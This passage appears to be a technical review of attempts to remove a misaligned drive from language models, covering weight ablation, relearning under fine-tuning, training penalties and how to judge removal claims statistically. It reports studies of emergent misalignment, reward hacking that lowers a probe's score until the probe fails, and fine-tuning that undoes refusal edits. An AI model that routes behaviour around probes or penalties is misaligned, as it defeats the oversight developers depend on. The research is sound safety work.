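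3. Do the same with the edited model, and compare both the onset dose and the slope, meaning how fast the margin rises with the dose.
4. Extract the persona subspace again from the edited model and repeat the test with the new direction, in case the edit has moved the behaviour to a different one.

If the edit removed the structure, the onset dose should rise or the slope should fall.

| Model | Direction injected | Slope (nats per unit dose) | Onset dose |
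|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Original persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Original persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Re-extracted persona direction | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random direction | 1.1 | Not reached |

The edit did not detectably change the onset dose, though Nadaf tested doses 0.075 apart and could have missed a smaller shift. The slope is a more precise measure and supports the same conclusion. It was 21% steeper after the edit, with a confidence interval from 12% to 37%. Nadaf concludes that the edit at most suppressed the disposition and did not remove it.

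Nadaf also found that, at each of the three layers, about 97% of the re-extracted subspace lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared, compared with far less than 1% for a random subspace. The behaviour had therefore not moved to a new direction.

The 97% overlap describes the orientation of the re-extracted subspace, not the strength of the signal in it, so it does not mean that 97% of the drive came back. If the edit had shrunk the signal to a tenth of its size without changing its direction, the overlap would still be close to 100%.

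The overlap also does not show that the network repaired itself. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, two in each of the model's 48 layers. The other 90 could still write along the persona subspace as before, and whatever the first 18 layers had written there was already in the stream when it reached the edited layers. One would expect this result from an incomplete cut even in a network where no component responds to the loss of another.

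An edit to the components that write a signal can fail this test even if it stops the model from ever producing the signal by itself. Injection puts the signal straight into the residual stream, bypassing the matrices that the edit changed, so the behaviour will return as long as later layers still read the signal.

The unedited model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before any injection, yet a dose of 0.15 raised its margin past the threshold. By the standard in the first section, a perfect removal would turn a misaligned model back into one like this, which would respond to injection in the same way. Under the test as Nadaf ran it, that response would count as a failure.

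The test would be more useful on a model that has the drive. A researcher would measure the dose needed to reach a fixed level of misbehaviour in the misaligned model, its edited version and the original model from before fine-tuning. The level would have to be fixed because the misaligned model starts from a higher margin. If the edited model needed a smaller dose than the original, some of the drive would probably remain. If both needed the same dose, the edit would have undone the effect of fine-tuning as far as this test could detect.

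Nadaf also gave the edited model an instruction resembling a trigger, without any injection. According to the paper's main text, the resulting margin was above the onset threshold, but according to the appendix it did not reach it. The direction of the change is clear, but this experiment does not establish whether a prompt alone is enough to revive the behaviour.

### Whether the edits failed because of redundancy

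The edits may have failed to remove the drive because they were in the wrong place. The evidence supports this explanation at least as well as self-repair, and it is simpler. On the self-repair account, projection prevents the drive from forming, but once the drive has formed, the network rebuilds whatever the edits remove.

Nadaf found the persona subspace in the activations and assumed that the matrices to be edited wrote along it. The 0.3% figure shows that the adapters hardly did. Nadaf also reports that the directions removed from the weights overlap with the misalignment direction about as little as random directions would. That measurement is weaker evidence than the 0.3%, because it comes from an earlier version of the experiment and its sample size and raw data have been lost. Removing directions that the adapters barely use should have little effect, whether or not the network has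 backups.

The adapters concentrate their writing in a different place, an eight-dimensional "write core" that Nadaf computed from the three misaligned models. In a new fine-tune, 17.1% of the update to the writing matrices fell inside this core, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. Nobody has yet removed the write core from a finished model.

Nadaf blocked fine-tuning from writing into the write core. This lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for blocking a random subspace. However, 20.9% of the model's answers were still misaligned, compared with 22.6% without the block. The margin for portraying bad characters on request fell much further, from 9.3 to 3.5 nats. Training can therefore produce most of the drive without using the core. This result does not predict the effect of removing the core after training, because a model that had used the core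 during training might still depend on it.

The 2025 experiments show the same pattern. The adapter writes in one direction and later layers respond in another, all along a single causal pathway.

The best evidence for redundancy is the 64% of misalignment that survived when Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of a finished model. That model had the drive, the edit acted on the activations, and the random control had no effect. But a subspace that covers only part of the misalignment direction would give the same result. Establishing redundancy would require showing that the remainder was enough to produce the behaviour by a separate route, or that some component contributed more after the edit than before it.

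All of Nadaf's results come from one model, and no other group has repeated the weight edits or the reconstitution test. Nadaf recomputed 24 of the main quantities from the raw data and obtained the same values, but lists the 97% overlap among those not recomputed. Emergent misalignment also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a replication attempt that Nadaf cites, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

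### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The competing explanations make different predictions, and one misaligned model with a single set of test questions would be enough to compare them.

A researcher could start by projecting out Nadaf's persona subspace and the direction that Soligo and colleagues used, first separately and then together. If removing the direction alone eliminated nearly all the misalignment and removing the subspace alone eliminated a third, the subspace would be an incomplete description of the drive. If much of the misalignment remained after removing both, it would be more likely that other pathways also produce it.

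The next step would be to try editing either the write core or the weight changes that most affect the signal in the persona subspace. A researcher can find those changes by computing the gradient of that signal with respect to the weights. Nadaf notes that this takes only one backward pass per prompt, but did not do it. If either edit eliminated the drive, that would mean the earlier edits had targeted the wrong weights.

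If the drive survived these edits too, the researcher could search for backups and freeze them, as described in earlier sections. This would show whether the remaining drive depends on components that respond to the edit or on ones the edit left out.

To test whether the persona subspace re-forms, the researcher should project it out of all 96 writing matrices and the matrix that supplies each token's starting vector, then measure the signal's strength as well as its direction. With every source edited, no component can write along the subspace, so any misbehaviour that continued would have to depend on other directions. If the misbehaviour stopped, the earlier edit had failed because it left most of the sources unchanged.

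These experiments would not show what the projection removed when applied during fine-tuning. To find out, someone would have to run the test that Nadaf left out and ask the resulting model to write a convincing villain. If the model could do this and still gave no misaligned answers of its own, the projection would have blocked the drive without removing the ability to portray a bad character. If it could not, the fall from 27.7% to 0.0% would have come with the loss of a wider ability.

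## Preventing the drive from returning during further training

Developers usually keep training a model after editing it. They fine-tune it for new tasks, and if they release the weights, other people do too. The self-repair described so far happens within a single run, while the weights stay fixed. Further training changes the weights, so it can cause relearning, in which a weak pathway is strengthened or a new one is built.

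In the two-head example, B supplies 2.4 of the lost 3 units as soon as a researcher ablates A. Suppose the researcher ablates both heads, which brings the drive to zero, and then fine-tunes the model on data that slightly favour harmful answers. If a third head now adds 2 units, the model learned that contribution during fine-tuning, since a backup head would have added it as soon as the other two were ablated. To separate self-repair from relearning, the researcher can measure the drive right after the edit and again after training. The first measurement shows what the edit missed or self-repair restored, and any later increase is relearning.

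A useful control is a model that never had the drive, trained on the same data. If it acquires the drive as quickly as the edited model, both are learning the drive from scratch. If the edited model acquires it much faster, some of the drive probably survived the edit.

### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, measured how quickly a network recovers from losing the neurons for one concept. They trained three small language models to find and classify names in text, such as people and places. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

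In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, pruning reduced the score on the whole naming task from 0.937 to 0.034, out of a perfect 1. With retraining, the score rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

The concept also moved between layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share had fallen to 9%, while the share in the layer two before it had risen from 13.5% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread roughly evenly across the layers. Neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to related words before. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after retraining. Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between a neuron's earlier and later responses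 is loose.

The study has limits as evidence about targeted removal. Losing half of its neurons would damage most of a network's skills, and the retraining data labelled place names explicitly, so retraining taught the concept again. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so at least in that model, the chosen neurons were not the ones the task depended on most. The study shows that a network can recover a skill quickly when retrained on it, but not whether a removed behaviour returns when nobody sets out to teach it.

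### A weight edit under routine fine-tuning

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this on refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. Refusal is a useful stand-in for a harmful drive because it is also a learned disposition that affects behavior in many situations. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the three Llama models, they projected the refusal direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. In the other two, Qwen and SOLAR, they weakened the direction by different amounts in different layers.

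They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated answers from a general-purpose dataset, about 0.1% of which were refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and a second model scored them, giving low scores to harmful ones. To measure how much of the edit's effect survived, Glass and colleagues calculated

preservation = (original refusal rate − rate after training) / (original refusal rate − rate after edit)

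Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 96% of harmful requests. It refused 1% after the edit and then 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so its preservation was 0.45/0.95, or 0.47. The table gives averages over the five models for this edit and for a second one that made answers shorter.

| | Original | After edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
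| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training methods, because the datasets and settings also differed. They suggest the edit lost more of its effect when training opposed it more strongly. The supervised data included complete refusals for the model to imitate, whereas the reinforcement learning discouraged harmful answers only through their scores.

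The edit for shorter answers only partly fits this explanation. The supervised data contained few examples that opposed the edit, which survived completely in the Llama models but lost 71% of its effect in Qwen and all of it in SOLAR. An edit may therefore not last even when the dataset contains few examples of the unwanted behaviour.

Glass and colleagues also checked whether training had reversed the edit itself. For a writing matrix W and the edited direction d, the length of the vector dᵀW measures how strongly W can write along d. Training restored an average of 0.4% of the length that the edit had removed, and never more than 0.8%.

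Refusal therefore returned while the edit stayed almost intact. In the Llama models, where the edit had removed the direction entirely, the new refusals must have relied mostly on other directions. In Qwen and SOLAR, some of the original signal remained, so later layers could also have learned to respond to it more strongly. In either case, a developer cannot confirm that a behaviour is still gone by checking that the edit is still in the weights.

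The supervised result should concern anyone removing a harmful drive, because one harmful example in a thousand would be hard to rule out in a large dataset. The conditions were also routine, whereas Glass and colleagues note that someone with full access to a model's weights can easily remove its safety behaviour by deliberate fine-tuning. An edit against a drive is probably no harder to undo.

### Why training gets round a partial block

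One way to stop a drive from returning is to penalise it during training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write this as

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

The task loss measures the model's error on the training data, the penalty measures the unwanted concept inside the network, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training changes the weights to lower the total. If the concept helps with the task and can reach the output along a direction that the penalty doesn't cover, training will tend to use that direction. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention. They avoid the more common word "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal, when training is only lowering the loss along a direction the penalty doesn't cover.

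A small example shows why a block can work at first and fail later. Let x be the strength of a drive along the penalised direction and y its strength along another direction, which has only a tenth of the effect on the output. If fitting the training data takes a combined effect of 1, the total loss is

(x + 0.1y − 1)² + λx²

Both x and y start at zero. Without the penalty, training mostly raises x, because changing x lowers the loss faster. With a very large λ, x stays near zero and the drive seems blocked, but the loss keeps falling as y grows. The loss reaches zero at x = 0 and y = 10, where the drive is at full strength and the penalty is zero. Restoring the drive through y is about 100 times slower than through x, because y grows a tenth as fast and each unit of it has a tenth of the effect. A short training run could therefore make the block look successful.

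A pathway left open does not have to carry the drive. For example, a network can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss of Qwen2.5-32B changed as they moved its activations towards a misaligned persona. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction, so the persona made insecure code easier to fit.

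After Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the model's weights on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004 and 0.3% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for an adapter trained on the same data. They conclude that full fine-tuning had enough capacity to learn the coding habit separately, while the adapter relied on the persona. Blocking a drive should work best when, as here, the network has another way to fit the data.

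### A penalty that held for one epoch

*BLOCK-EM* applies such a penalty to emergent misalignment. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into tens of thousands of features, each meant to be easier to interpret than a neuron. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study selected 20 features that increased misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from a misaligned one. It then fine-tuned the original model with a penalty on these features:

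penalty = Σₖ max(0, cₖ)²

where cₖ is how far feature k has moved towards misalignment, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. Movement the other way costs nothing.

After one epoch of training on bad financial advice, misalignment was 40% without the penalty and 21% with λ at 1,000. At 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six kinds, an intermediate λ reduced misalignment by 93%, while the models' tendency to give the narrow bad advice they were trained on fell by only 4%. Nadaf's projection eliminated both that narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment.

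The effect did not last. With λ at 3,000, misalignment was back to about 32% after two epochs. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not reactivated. The drive could have returned through the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not constrain, or through other features at or before layer 20.

Two experiments favour the latter. Misalignment still returned with every layer after layer 20 frozen. Replacing layer 20's activations with the original model's at each generated token eliminated the misalignment, although the later layers were unchanged. This replaces the layer's whole state, so it does not identify the features responsible.

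A new search of the model in which misalignment had returned found 20 more features, which were on average about 60% as effective as the original ones at inducing and repairing misalignment. Penalising an enlarged set of 100 features, including features from this search, kept misalignment lower throughout extended training. The new features may not explain all of the improvement, however, because the study had already found that penalising more features generally reduces misalignment. A developer could keep searching for new features and adding them to the penalty, much like searching for backup components, but each round would require another training run.

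Training against a probe can also make the probe unreliable. Fel and colleagues describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to a different direction, vanish from the layer, or persist in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. They used a probe's score to discourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. When training could lower the probe's score by changing the activations directly, the hacking stopped, but the original probe became much less accurate. The original probe remained largely reliable when its score affected only the reward for each answer and no gradient flowed through it. A newly fitted linear probe recovered the concept in most settings.

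Fel and colleagues also propose penalising a concept's influence on a chosen output, without penalising its presence in the activations. They used this method to reduce sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept afterwards. The method might be useful against a harmful drive, because the model could still recognise harm. However, like a gradient estimate, it requires a single number to represent the drive, such as the model's preference between two prepared answers.

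### Steering away from a drive can strengthen it

Another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt shows that pushing against a drive during training can have the opposite effect to ablating it afterwards. They first removed the persona direction from a 32-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice, rather than projecting it out during training as described earlier. Removing the direction in a band of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the persona direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

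When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the same kind of data, steering it away from the persona during training increased misalignment. Over three training runs, misalignment averaged 24% without steering and 50% with it. Steering away from random directions of the same length resulted in 15.5% to 19.4% misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose a model starts with no activation along the persona direction and fits its training data best with 5 units. The table shows how much activation the weights would learn to add along that direction under different interventions. This amount remains when the intervention stops.

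| Intervention during training | Units the weights learn to write |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Subtract 2 units | 7 |
| Add 5 units | 0 |
| Project the direction out | 0 |

An existing method called preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training. This supplies the shift that would fit the training data, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. If the direction is projected out instead, writing more along it cannot lower the loss, so training doesn't push the weights to do so, but it can still use other directions.

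Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing a direction may backfire when the training data are openly harmful. They subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, which training can offset, instead of projecting it out, so their result supports the warning only for subtraction. Nadaf's projection worked on two kinds of training data that Drake and Eberstadt class as openly harmful. But Nadaf also used a different size of model and removed more directions, so the two experiments are not a direct comparison of subtraction and projection.

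Concept ablation fine-tuning, an earlier version of the projection approach, uses interpretability tools to find directions for unwanted concepts and projects them out throughout fine-tuning, but not afterward. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The projection takes little computation, but someone has to find the directions beforehand. Drake and Eberstadt avoided this search by using a single direction computed from misaligned and aligned answers. Their model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% after projecting out a random direction, so it kept most of the narrow habit.

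Inoculation requires no access to the network's internals. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour legitimate, for example by describing insecure code as part of a security exercise. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, this lowered broad misalignment from 4.75% to zero. It also weakened the narrow habit, reducing insecure code from about 28% to about 10% of the model's coherent code. The misbehaviour might still appear when a user's prompt resembles the training instruction, as happened when Dubiński and colleagues gave coding cues to models they had retrained on harmless chat.

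*BLOCK-EM* compared its own penalty with inoculation, preventative steering and a general penalty on changes to the model's output, and found that its own gave the best trade-off between reducing misalignment and keeping the narrow behaviour. The comparison covers training runs of one epoch, before the penalty began to fail.

### Confining a drive or leaving it behind

The methods above try to prevent a drive from forming. Gradient routing instead lets it form in a part of the network that the developer deletes after training. The developer labels the training examples likely to teach the drive and masks their gradients so that they update only the weights in that part. All other examples train the network as usual.

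Training the drive into a reserved part of the network and then deleting that part avoids having to find a drive that has spread through the whole network, but it depends on good labels. Any unlabelled harmful example can teach the drive to the rest of the network, which would then contain a backup after the deletion. The reserved part may limit this damage, because if it already produces the behaviour, an unlabelled example leaves less error for the other weights to correct. The developer also has to choose the drive and set aside the weights before training begins, and the deletion may remove useful skills that the reserved part learned from the same examples.

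A developer can apply distillation to a finished model by suppressing the drive and then training a fresh network to imitate the model's outputs. The old weights may still contain dormant backups of the drive, but these don't affect the outputs, so the new network has nothing to learn them from. In principle, this comes closer to removing the drive than suppression alone does.

Distillation into a new network works only as well as the suppression in the old model. If the old model still misbehaves on some of the prompts used for distillation, the new one can learn to do the same. Distillation also takes much more compute than an edit, because the new network has to learn every skill worth keeping. A partial version would damage the old weights with noise and then retrain them on the old model's outputs. This should take less compute, but more of the original drive could survive.

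### Circuits that move during training

A developer might also try to protect an edit by restricting which components later training can change. This assumes that the components found before training will still be the relevant ones afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by tracking circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B over ten epochs of fine-tuning. They measured each connection's causal effect before and after training and added up the absolute changes.

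The circuits shifted considerably, even for tasks the models already performed well. Connections involving attention heads changed more than those involving MLP layers. Training a model to forget hazardous biological knowledge produced a normalised change of 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLP layers. Training a model to forget how to continue repeated sequences, a skill that depends heavily on attention, produced changes of 1.25 and 0.89. Some of this may be measurement noise, since circuits extracted from different samples of the same data also differed.

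They next trained only the 800 weight matrices that the initial circuit marked as important and froze the rest. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model but no better than training 800 random matrices. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. On biological knowledge, the chosen matrices gave slightly more forgetting than the random ones, at 73.6% and 71.6%. For repeated sequences, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%.

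Choosing the matrices from a circuit extracted after a trial run of fine-tuning gave much better results on arithmetic, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the initial circuit was out of date. However, this method requires running the training twice, and a developer who expects other people to fine-tune the model cannot run all of those people's training in advance.

None of these experiments tracked a learned drive, but they suggest that freezing the components that once carried a drive may not prevent its return, because training can build a new pathway elsewhere. A search for backup pathways before fine-tuning may also miss some that matter afterwards, so the developer should repeat it after fine-tuning.

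### Editing a finished model or intervening in training

Intervening during training has so far worked better against emergent misalignment than editing the model afterwards, as Nadaf's projection experiments showed. If the drive is blocked during training, the network may learn to fit the data without it, whereas a later edit has to address every pathway that training has already built.

To use these methods, the developer has to control the training run and know which drive to expect. Some methods also need a misaligned model to find the relevant features. *BLOCK-EM* trained one, so guarding against a new drive could take an extra training run. Features found with one dataset also worked on several others, so the same run might serve for more than one dataset. Nadaf's method needs only the original model.

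Often only the finished model is available. Someone who downloads open weights usually has neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training. The original developer may discover the drive only after release, or trace it to an early stage of training that would be too expensive to repeat. Distillation is still possible, but anyone who can't afford it has to edit the existing model.

A developer who fine-tunes the edited model can keep the drive's direction projected out during that training, remove examples that would reward the drive, and test the behaviour again afterwards, as Glass and colleagues recommend. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control how other people train them. Before release, the developer can at most fine-tune copies of the edited model on a range of ordinary datasets and measure how much training it takes for the drive to return.

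## Judging whether a drive has been removed

Suppose a developer reports that an edited model gave no harmful answers in 50 attempts. This would mean little if the original model rarely gave harmful answers, or if a random edit would have had the same effect. A reviewer who has to accept or reject the claim can ask six questions:

1. Did the drive appear reliably before the edit?
2. Did the edit take effect inside the network?
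3. Did a random edit of the same kind leave the drive in place?
4. Did unrelated abilities survive?
5. Does the result hold on new prompts and under likely triggers?
6. Does the drive stay away when someone tries to bring it back?

The order matters, because a model that never showed the drive will probably pass the later behavioural tests whatever the edit did.

### A null result with nothing to remove

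If an unedited model misbehaves in 20% of its answers, the chance of 50 clean answers in a row is about 1 in 70,000. At a rate of 2%, the chance is 36%, so a clean run after an edit is weak evidence that the edit did anything.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. In 25 open-weight models, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between activations on sentences about painful situations and activations on control sentences. Adding the direction made the models write about worthlessness and failure. The study is relevant here for its method and does not establish whether models experience pain.

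Tagliabue and colleagues then projected the direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edited models read 100 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or otherwise mistreated the model, and 24 of the 25 responded essentially as before. But the unedited models had expressed no distress for the edit to reduce. They mostly agreed with the user or recited that AI lacks human feelings. The unchanged responses therefore don't show that the direction was irrelevant or that backups had replaced it. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the edit left this baseline behaviour unchanged.

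The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which sometimes mistook hostility for humour after the edit. It did so in none of the 100 conversations before the edit. Removing one version of the direction raised this to 17, and removing two raised it to 26. Removing a random direction or a fear direction never had this effect. The edit could therefore change what a model wrote, but this didn't test whether it could remove distress.

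An informative test would need a model that expresses distress without any intervention. If researchers produced the distress by injecting the direction, projecting the same direction out afterwards would only undo the injection.

### Whether the right edit made the difference

A developer can confirm that an edit took effect by measuring how much of the activation still lies along the removed direction. Tagliabue and colleagues measured this at every layer as the models generated text. The weight edit reduced it to zero, but a variant that removed a different direction at each layer reduced it by only about 40%. If a drive survives an edit that fails this check, the original pathway may still be working, so the drive's survival is not evidence of redundancy. Passing the check shows that the chosen signal is gone, but a refit check may still find the same information elsewhere.

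Comparing the ablation with a random edit tests whether the choice of component or direction mattered, but a single random edit is a weak control because random edits vary in their effects.

Another experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues shows how much the effects of random edits can vary. They added directions to the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, which then chose between a harmless button and one that promised relief but did harm. On all five harmful buttons, the model chose harm more often under the pain direction than under a pool of ten random directions. But when the researchers tested 100 random directions separately, 22 produced at least as many harmful choices overall as the pain direction. Although this experiment added directions instead of ablating them, a reviewer of an ablation should also ask for the individual results of many random edits, not just their average.

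The developer also has to show that the model can still do other things, using the same model and the same strength of edit as in the claim. Before the pain direction was added, the 32-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family both answered every simple two-option question correctly. With it added, the smaller model answered 99.6% correctly and the larger only 76.5%. Passing such a test makes general damage a less likely explanation, at least for the abilities tested.

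### A cut that removed most derailments

*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a result that passes some of these checks. Its author, Ali Jalal-Kamali, gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests about ordinary situations, such as comforting a friend whose father had just died. The model "derailed" on 42 of them, mostly by asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The label also covers going off task and any other answer that does not clearly comply, refuse or offer an alternative. Derailing is harmless, but like a drive it is a tendency that appears across many different requests.

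Jalal-Kamali split the requests in half. He computed a direction from one half as a difference of average activations and projected it out at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half. He then swapped the halves and repeated the experiment. A panel of six language models labelled the answers.

| Derailed answers, out of 50 | No edit | Random direction removed | Derailing direction removed |
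|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 19 | 9 |
| Second split | 23 | 23 | 5 |

The behaviour was common before the edit. In the first split, 14 requests stopped derailing after the edit and 2 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. In the second split, 18 requests stopped derailing and none started.

The random edits changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in the first split and 44 in the second, while the targeted edits changed all 50 in each. These counts don't show that the random edits disturbed the network as much as the targeted ones. The model always chose its most likely next token, so one changed word could alter everything after it. Each split also used only one random direction.

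The labels add some uncertainty because the judges agreed only moderately on unmodified requests of this kind. They scored 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.89 when the requests included an explicit instruction to use an inappropriate tone or emphasis.

These results support the claim that the direction contributes to derailing, but not that ablating it removes the behaviour, because 43% of the derailments remained in the first split and 22% in the second. Jalal-Kamali likewise concludes that the direction accounts for most, but not all, of the behaviour. He tested each direction only on new requests from the same collection. He did not report testing unrelated abilities after the ablation, and he did not try to bring the behaviour back.

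A different intervention could have made the result look like complete removal. Subtracting a large fixed amount of the direction at layer 40 reduced derailments to zero. But the subtracted vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so it pushed the model strongly in the opposite direction. A developer who reported only the drop to zero would have shown that a strong push can suppress the behaviour, not that the model had lost it.

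### What 50 answers can establish

The best result was 5 derailments in 50, a rate of 10%, but the usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.7% to 18.3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable for small samples. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With zero derailments, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though the sample can't prove that the model never derails.

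They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for yes-or-no results. With p the observed rate, n the number of trials and z equal to 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for the derailment rate is 9.8% to 30.8% in the first split (9 of 50) and 4.3% to 21.4% in the second (5 of 50). These intervals overlap considerably, so the edit may not have worked any better in the second split than in the first.

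For a run without failures, there is a simpler calculation. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gives no harmful answers in 50 trials after ablation, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 5.8%. With 300 trials, the bound falls to 1.0%. The bound is roughly 3/n for n trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer. A two-sided 95% interval is a little wider and reaches 7.1% for 50 trials. These figures assume that the judge recognises every harmful answer. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound for 300 trials rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%.

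Repeated answers to the same question may not be independent. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. Suppose a developer did the same with an edited model and none of the 800 answers showed the drive. If the answers were independent, the developer could conclude that the failure rate was below about 0.4%. But if a given question triggers the drive either every time or never, the developer has run only eight trials, and up to 31% of similar questions could still trigger it. Testing more varied questions is therefore more informative than sampling many answers to a few.

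### Prompts that resemble the training data

A bound from a sample applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one. A model could misbehave on every prompt that contains the trigger and still pass. The reviewer therefore has to look for triggers deliberately, and the training data are the obvious place to start.

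Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% on the same questions, which had nothing to do with code, when a system prompt told the model to fill in a template formatted as a Python string.

A prompt that triggers the drive may resemble the training data in form but not in meaning. In models trained with inoculation, instructions worded like the one used in training could bring out the misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. A reviewer should vary the topic, format and instructions, and look at the results for each prompt, since an average can hide a prompt on which the drive is still strong.

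If the drive appears only under triggers, the edit has suppressed it on ordinary prompts, which may still be useful. If no trigger brings it back, the claim that it has been removed is stronger, but only for the triggers tried. Reviewers who do not know the training data have to guess which triggers to try, so their failure to find one that works should count for less.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

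An edited model may begin an answer harmlessly and return to the old behaviour a few paragraphs later. There is some evidence that models can recover from an intervention as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models practical questions while adding an unrelated direction to their activations at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability but began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering was still on.

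Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The count excludes responses in which a model returned to the question without saying so, so the true recovery rate may be higher.

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish recovery during an answer from the Hydra effect, which happens while the network computes a single token. Recovery during an answer spans many tokens, and the model can read what it has already written. When they gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic opening of a steered answer, it restarted 7.0% of the time after 500 characters and 13.5% of the time after 1,100. Off-topic text alone can therefore prompt a restart, without any component that detects the steering.

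Having on-topic text to build on does not explain the whole recovery, at least not in a simple way. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when the model had no such text, and 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic opening written without steering. The text that followed the model's own restarts scored 54.5. The corrective wording may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or the restart may engage other mechanisms, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

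A test that scores one token cannot detect this kind of recovery, and a test that stops after a sentence or two may end before it happens. An ablation might therefore block a harmful opening while the model still produces harmful content later in the answer. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this. They added directions instead of ablating them, and the models returned to the user's request. The possibility is still a good reason to let answers run to their natural end and score the later parts separately. Some test prompts should also ask the model to check and revise its answer, since an instruction to notice and correct digressions raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

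### How easily the drive comes back

The last check is whether the drive returns easily. The reconstitution and relearning tests described earlier measure this, using a model that never had the drive for comparison. Failing either test counts against the claim that the drive was removed, even if the model's ordinary answers showed no sign of it. Passing both supports the claim only for the directions and datasets tried.

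How much this check matters depends on who will have access to the model. If users can only write prompts, they cannot inject a direction or change the weights, so suppression that holds under many triggers may be enough. If the weights are public, a drive that returns after a little fine-tuning is a serious failure.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The drive was rare or absent before the edit | Little or nothing about removal |
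| The drive persists and the edited signal is still present | The edit did not work as intended, so redundancy remains untested |
| The drive persists although the signal is gone | The drive does not depend entirely on that signal |
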